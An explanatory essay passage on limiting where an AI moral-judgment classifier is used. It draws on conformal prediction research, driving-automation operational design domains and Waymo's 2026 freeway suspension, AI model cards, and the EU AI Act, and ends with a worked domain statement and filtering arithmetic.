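In that case, the deployer must estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration cases. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a text a 75% chance of being new, the text's weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3. Estimating the weights requires no moral labels, but any error in them weakens the guarantee.

Reweighting also assumes a covariate shift, so it would fail on the fire-brigade log. If the calibration set contains no cases about institutions, reweighting has no such cases to give more weight to.

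### Prediction sets as help for people

Someone usually has to choose one label from a conformal set to reach a decision. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested in a randomized trial whether the sets help. In the main experiment, 450 people each did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identifying emotions in Reddit comments, or classifying names in sentences. A third got no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set, so the main differences were that conformal sets were smaller on average and that their size showed how uncertain the model was.

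On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three fixed answers. On the emotion task, the closest to moral judgment, they scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4%. The benefit was largest when the set contained a single answer. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

The model alone scored 67.2% on the emotion task, and people still scored lower than that with its help. People with its help also did worse than the model at classifying names, but people with conformal sets beat it on photographs. People tended to do worse with help on types of object that the model recognized poorly. A moral judge that is prejudiced against a group could pass that prejudice on to its reviewers in the same way.

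The trial didn't compare conformal sets with showing people the model's probabilities. Hullman and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated probability is easier to use, because it can be combined with the loss from each mistake. Suppose leaving up a harmful post has a loss of 10 and removing a harmless one has a loss of 1. If a post has a 5% chance of being harmful, the expected loss is 0.5 for leaving it up and 0.95 for removing it, so the moderator should leave it up. A set containing both "harmful" and "harmless" doesn't show the 5%, so a moderator who sees only the set and wants to avoid the worst outcome would remove the post.

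Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that prediction sets lead to the best decision only for that cautious strategy. Sets may also help when there are too many options for a person to consider, such as 419 skin conditions. Neither advantage helps the reviewer of a two-label moral classifier much, since the reviewer learns from a set containing both labels only that the judge is uncertain. A range for the share of people who would call the act wrong would be more informative.

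Hullman and colleagues also stress that people often know things the model doesn't. A reviewer who knows that a firefighter wrote "I broke into a building" should ignore a set that contains only "wrong", because the set's guarantee holds only on average across texts and doesn't account for who wrote them. The emotion task suggests that reviewers who see only the same text as the model may add little.

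For contested cases, review by one person can reduce agreement with other people's judgments. When people split 60 to 40, a judge that gives the majority's verdict agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A randomly chosen reviewer agrees with another randomly chosen person 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and the majority verdict of a five-person panel does so about 54% of the time. The reason to involve a person is that a reviewer can ask for missing facts, explain the decision to those it affects and reconsider it if they object.

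## How driving automation states its limits, applied to a moral classifier

A conformal test can show that an input looks unlike the calibration set, but someone still has to write down what the judge is for, precisely enough to check. Developers of ethical judges have rarely done this well. Engineers of self-driving cars face the same problem and have a standard vocabulary for it.

### Operational design domains

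SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a system is designed to work. These can include the type of road, the weather, the speed, the time of day, and features such as lane markings. One example in the standard is a system that drives only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good and there is no construction. Another is a vehicle that stays on one military base and drives only in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

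All the conditions have to hold at once. The freeway system is outside its domain if there are roadworks ahead, even on a sunny day with slow traffic.

The levels differ in who deals with the limits. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Level 3 and 4 systems drive without supervision, and their makers design them to monitor their own limits and not to operate beyond them. When a Level 3 system leaves its domain, it alerts a person in the vehicle or at a remote station to take over, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a stable stop without help, possibly on the shoulder or in the lane, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition. Only a Level 5 system has no limits of this kind. Delphi's disclaimer restricted what people did with its answers, but its website accepted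 any text, as if it were a Level 5 judge.

The standard allows for brief lapses in the conditions a system needs. A system that needs visible lane lines can follow a map or the car in front across a short stretch where the lines have faded. If the lines stay faded for longer, it hands over control. A remote employee can also help a Level 4 car, for example by drawing a path around unannounced roadworks.

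The car needs live evidence about each condition. EVKX's *Operational Design Domain*, an online guide, lists road class, speed, weather data, the quality of lane markings, the state of the sensors, and the car's confidence in its location. Some of these, such as road class, are easy to check on a map, but others depend on the car's own perception, which can be wrong. The guide recommends margins, so that the car responds before a condition becomes dangerous.

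ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard for describing these domains, sorts the conditions into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), the environment (such as rain and light), and moving things (such as other traffic). It also separates the design domain from the "target operational domain", the conditions where the car will actually operate. Comparing the two shows what the operator has to deal with, such as snow or roadworks that the car's makers never planned for. The standard states that no list will cover everything that can happen in practice, so it calls for objective boundaries, a fallback for when the car crosses one, and tests both inside and outside the domain. It does not cover how to monitor the conditions, which is the hardest part for an ethical judge.

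A design domain is also only a statement of intent. SAE International notes that no complete set of tests could verify a system's level, and that a manufacturer may set limits for business reasons. Under safety guidance from the University of York, however, the developer has to show that the vehicle is safe within the stated conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. The developer may have to narrow the conditions if they can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within them.

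### Waymo's retreat from freeways

The robotaxi company Waymo has had to narrow its domain twice in 2026. In May it stopped driving on freeways after several of its cars entered sections closed for construction. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the cars began to return in late July. By then Waymo had issued a recall and updated the software to handle closures and construction better, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

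Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 even after the update. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

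Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on city streets continue, as does freeway testing with trained staff. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) is the latest report, dated November 28. By then Waymo had recalled 4,488 cars because of 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, but it had no final fix, so the cars were still off the freeways.

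The new limit, "no freeways", excludes a lot of driving that was probably fine. A more exact limit would exclude only freeways with an active closure, but enforcing it would require the cars to recognize closures reliably, which they had failed to do. Enforcing the cruder limit requires only a map.

The failed return in July also shows that a developer needs to test a system in new conditions before widening its domain to include them. Eleven entries would hardly affect an average over all of Waymo's driving, so only tests on closures, not a good overall safety record, could show that the cars were ready for closures. In the same way, a moral classifier's accuracy on everyday acts is no reason to let it judge acts in hospitals.

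### What AI developers publish

AI developers have two standard documents for describing limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, which lists a model's intended uses and users, its out-of-scope uses, the data behind it, and its performance for different groups and conditions. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the datasheet, which covers how the data was collected and labeled and what it should not be used for. The warning about dilemmas and disagreement in ETHICS comes from a datasheet.

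Both formats have room for a proper domain statement, but developers often describe uses there instead of inputs. For example, "Intended for content moderation" doesn't show whether the model works on a two-word reply, a legal complaint or a poem.

Of three model cards from 2024, the one for Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, is the most specific. It lists eight supported languages and 14 hazard categories, and warns that some categories, such as defamation and elections, can require up-to-date facts that the model may not have. A deployer could check that each input is in a supported language and send defamation cases to a person.

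According to Google's model card, ShieldGemma is meant to moderate user messages, chatbot replies, or both. Google warns that the model is very sensitive to the wording of the policy it receives and may behave unpredictably where language is ambiguous or nuanced. This warning is useful, but no software can apply "nuanced" as a limit.

The model card for Skywork-Reward, a family of open reward models, describes the training comparisons and reports benchmark scores. Its restrictions concern conduct, such as using the model for anything unlawful. A developer could follow them all and still use the model to score replies on a subject nobody has tested it on.

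None of the three cards pairs a condition on the input with a way to check it and an action to take if it isn't met, as the design domain for a Level 4 car must. The model returns an answer whether or not the input meets the condition. For example, nothing in Llama Guard 3 prevents it from giving a verdict on a message in Slovene.

Carmakers also have the advantage of a shared vocabulary. The industry group AVSC has published defined terms for companies to use when they explain a vehicle's domain to regulators and the public. Moral text has no equivalent, so developers may differ on whether "everyday situations" include divorce.

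### When the law requires a statement

The European Union's AI Act makes such statements a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The provider must supply instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data and performance on particular groups of people. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

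Deployers have to follow the instructions and, as far as they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that isn't high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could apply to someone who downloaded a classifier trained on ETHICS and used it to screen job applicants for honesty.

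Whether an ethical judge is high-risk depends on where it is used. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, access to public benefits and policing. A reward model that only helps train a chatbot, or a filter on a gaming forum, would usually fall outside it.

The Act, passed in 2024, originally applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, so when companies must comply depends on whether that amendment is adopted. Separate duties for general-purpose models, including the large language models used as judges, began on August 2, 2025. Providers must document which tasks they intend the model to perform, but a general list of tasks doesn't show that the model's moral verdicts match anyone's.

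The Act requires a provider to describe accuracy, but a moral verdict can only be accurate relative to some group's judgments. The Act has no special rule requiring the provider to name that group, so a provider could comply fully without naming it.

### What a statement about moral verdicts has to name

Car engineers can agree on what counts as rain, but it is much less clear what the labels in moral datasets record. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 of these datasets. Nine named an ethical theory without giving even a one-sentence definition, and eight others named no theory. In three cases, the researchers couldn't establish whether the labels recorded what people think or what some theory implies.

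Their findings suggest five things that a domain statement for a moral judge should name.

The source of the scenarios comes first, followed by the source of the labels. Clausen and colleagues separate the two because they often differ. In *Scruples*, the anecdotes and the votes on them both come from Reddit, but crowdworkers labeled a second part of the dataset, which pairs acts from the anecdotes. In the text games that Hendrycks and colleagues annotated, game designers wrote the scenes and students judged them. A classifier could therefore be reliable on the kind of text it learned from and still predict the opinions of the wrong group of people.

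The third item is the population whose judgments the labels record. The survey criticizes ETHICS for giving no demographic information about its annotators. Their language and countries are known, but not their ages or politics. English also dominates the field. Of the studies Clausen and colleagues reviewed, 60 covered English and 12 covered Chinese, the next most common language.

The fourth is the date. MMLU, a widely used test of language models, includes questions derived from ETHICS that ask whether an act is clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards in the United States in 2020. The wording is clumsy, but it specifies both a population and a year, which most model cards do not.

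Finally, the statement has to explain each label. In one *Scruples* anecdote, the narrator walks down a flight of stairs to avoid a disabled homeless man who is asking smokers for cigarettes. Four votes went against the narrator and seven against the homeless man. The two-label version of the dataset records this as "right". A user who saw only that label wouldn't know that more than a third of the votes had gone against the narrator, or that "right" meant that the homeless man was more to blame.

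Clausen and colleagues also traced the origins of the datasets in their survey and found that the vast majority go back to ETHICS, *Scruples* or Social Chemistry. MMLU's moral questions, for example, share their writers, annotators and filters with ETHICS, so a developer who tests a classifier on both does not get two independent pieces of evidence. A test needs new scenarios and labels to support a wider domain.

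One proposal is for researchers to measure moral consistency and certainty instead of relying so heavily on people's verdicts. This would not be enough for a domain statement, since a model can become more consistent without judging any better. The accompanying suggestion to report "agreement" instead of "accuracy" is easier to adopt, because it prompts readers to ask whose judgments the model agrees with.

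### A worked domain statement

Suppose a developer wants to release a classifier trained on the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS. The statement could begin like this:

*This classifier predicts whether English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain would have said, in about 2020, that the narrator clearly should not have done what they did. Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios, and other crowdworkers labeled them. "Not wrong" covers everything that is not clearly wrong, and is not praise.*

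The statement should then give a measured rate of agreement. The developer would have to test short scenarios separately to get this rate, because the published results combine them with long Reddit posts. The rest of the statement is a table of conditions, all of which have to hold.

| Condition | Evidence | Runtime check | Kind of check | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | About 10,000 ETHICS scenarios are this short | Count sentences and words | Rule | No verdict; send to a person |
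| English | The annotators judged English text | Language-identification software | Rule | Send to a person who reads the language |
| First person, about the narrator's own act | The label applies only to what the narrator does | Check that "I" is the subject of the main verb | Rule | Ask the user whose act they mean |
| Everyday subject | The team avoided divisive topics | Topic classifier, tested on the deployer's inputs | Fallible classifier | Send to a person |
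| People agree about the act | At least four of five annotators agreed on each scenario | Model trained on vote counts | Fallible classifier | Report that people may be divided |
| No decisive fact left out | The labels assume that the text is complete and circumstances are normal | None from the text; a form asks who acted, where and why | Can't be checked from the text | A person asks for the facts |
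| The user wants to know if the act is clearly wrong, not which act is better | The label has only two values | None from the text; the interface shows labels, not scores | Can't be checked from the text | Block that use |
| The group's views are still the same | Collection ended in spring 2020 | None from a single text; collect new labels every year | Can't be checked from the text | Recalibrate or withdraw |

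The rules take little compute and would stop many bad inputs, but language identification is less reliable on very short texts, and a parser can mistake the subject of a sentence. The rule about the narrator would stop "My landlord changed the locks while I was in hospital", which is useful if the user wants a verdict on the landlord, but it would let through "I shouted at my landlord after he changed the locks" even if the user wants the same verdict.

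Translation can change the act a message describes, which is a reason to refuse a French message even when software could translate it. Clausen and colleagues compared the French and German versions of a question from MMLU. In the French version, the narrator turns up the radio to be as loud as the neighbor, while in the German version it is so that the neighbor can't sleep. Many people would excuse the first and condemn the second, and a classifier that judged either version correctly could be wrong about the original. A deployer who wants to accept translated text should test the translator and the classifier together.

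The conditions that need another classifier are harder to enforce, because that classifier also has a limited domain. A topic classifier trained on news articles may not classify "They cut off my mother's treatment over an unpaid bill" as being about a hospital. The deployer has to test it on messages from the actual service, and the statement should give its error rates along with the judge's. The judge's confidence is a poor substitute for a separate model of disagreement, since it hardly differed between contested and clear cases in the ETHICS experiments.

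The last three conditions depend on facts outside the text. A car's cameras can detect a traffic cone even if its software doesn't understand what it is, but a text classifier given an account of a break-in can't check whether a fire explains it. Users can be asked for missing facts on a form, but they may leave them out again or lie. Statistical checks don't help either, because an incomplete account can look ordinary.

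### What would still get through

Suppose an advice service receives 1,000 messages, and the three rules correctly stop 300 of them. Of the other 700, 200 are about unusual subjects, 150 are everyday but contested, and 350 are everyday and clear. With the rules alone, the judge would give verdicts on all 700, and only half of those would be on the kind of case it is meant for.

Suppose we now add the two classifiers, and the topic check stops 80% of messages about unusual subjects but wrongly stops 10% of everyday ones. Suppose also that the disagreement check is about as good as the confidence of the best ETHICS classifier, catching 57% of contested messages and wrongly stopping 30% of all others.

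| Type of message | After the rules | After the topic check | After the disagreement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual subject | 200 | 40 | 28 |
| Everyday but contested | 150 | 135 | 58 |
| Everyday and clear | 350 | 315 | 220 |

The judge now gives 306 verdicts, of which 220 (72%) are on everyday, clear cases. This is an improvement, but the other 86 are still outside the stated domain, and the checks have also stopped 130 messages that the judge could have handled. Some of the 220 accounts will lack a decisive fact, which neither check would detect.

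Waymo's cruder limit becomes attractive here. Suppose 130 of the 150 contested messages are about family and partners, but only 105 of the 350 clear ones are. The service could drop the disagreement check and refuse that whole subject by having people choose a topic from a menu before they write. If people choose correctly, the judge still gives verdicts on about 220 clear cases, but the number outside its domain falls from 86 to 58.

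The blunt rule works better here only because disagreement is concentrated in one subject. If disagreement were spread evenly, refusing family questions would lose just as many clear cases and remove few contested ones. A deployer can check for this concentration by having several people label a few hundred messages and counting the split votes by topic. Users can also understand and plan around a limit like "This service doesn't judge family disputes", while a refusal based on a hidden score looks arbitrary.

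### Where a refused case goes

Several actions in the domain statement send the case to a person. Like a Level 3 car, they are safe only if somebody is ready to take over. A service that runs all night but has reviewers only during office hours needs the equivalent of Level 4, a default that does little harm when no reviewer is available.

The right default depends on the use. A forum could hold a comment until morning and tell its author why. For a service that screens for threats of violence, holding a message unread might be the worst choice, and alerting someone immediately would be better. Stopping a car isn't always safe either, so SAE International lets a minimal risk condition range from stopping in the lane to pulling off the road.

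The agents in the text games had no such default when the classifier flagged every command in a scene. A command such as "wait" could have served as their minimal risk condition, at least in scenes where waiting did no harm.

The deployer should also record which condition stopped each case. If the everyday-subject check stops half of all messages, the judge is probably deployed in the wrong place, or its domain needs to grow. In ISO's terms, the target domain is much larger than the design domain. Expanding the design domain requires a separate test on the new cases, such as complaints about institutions. Until the judge passes that test, the deployer should keep the condition in the statement and leave the check on.
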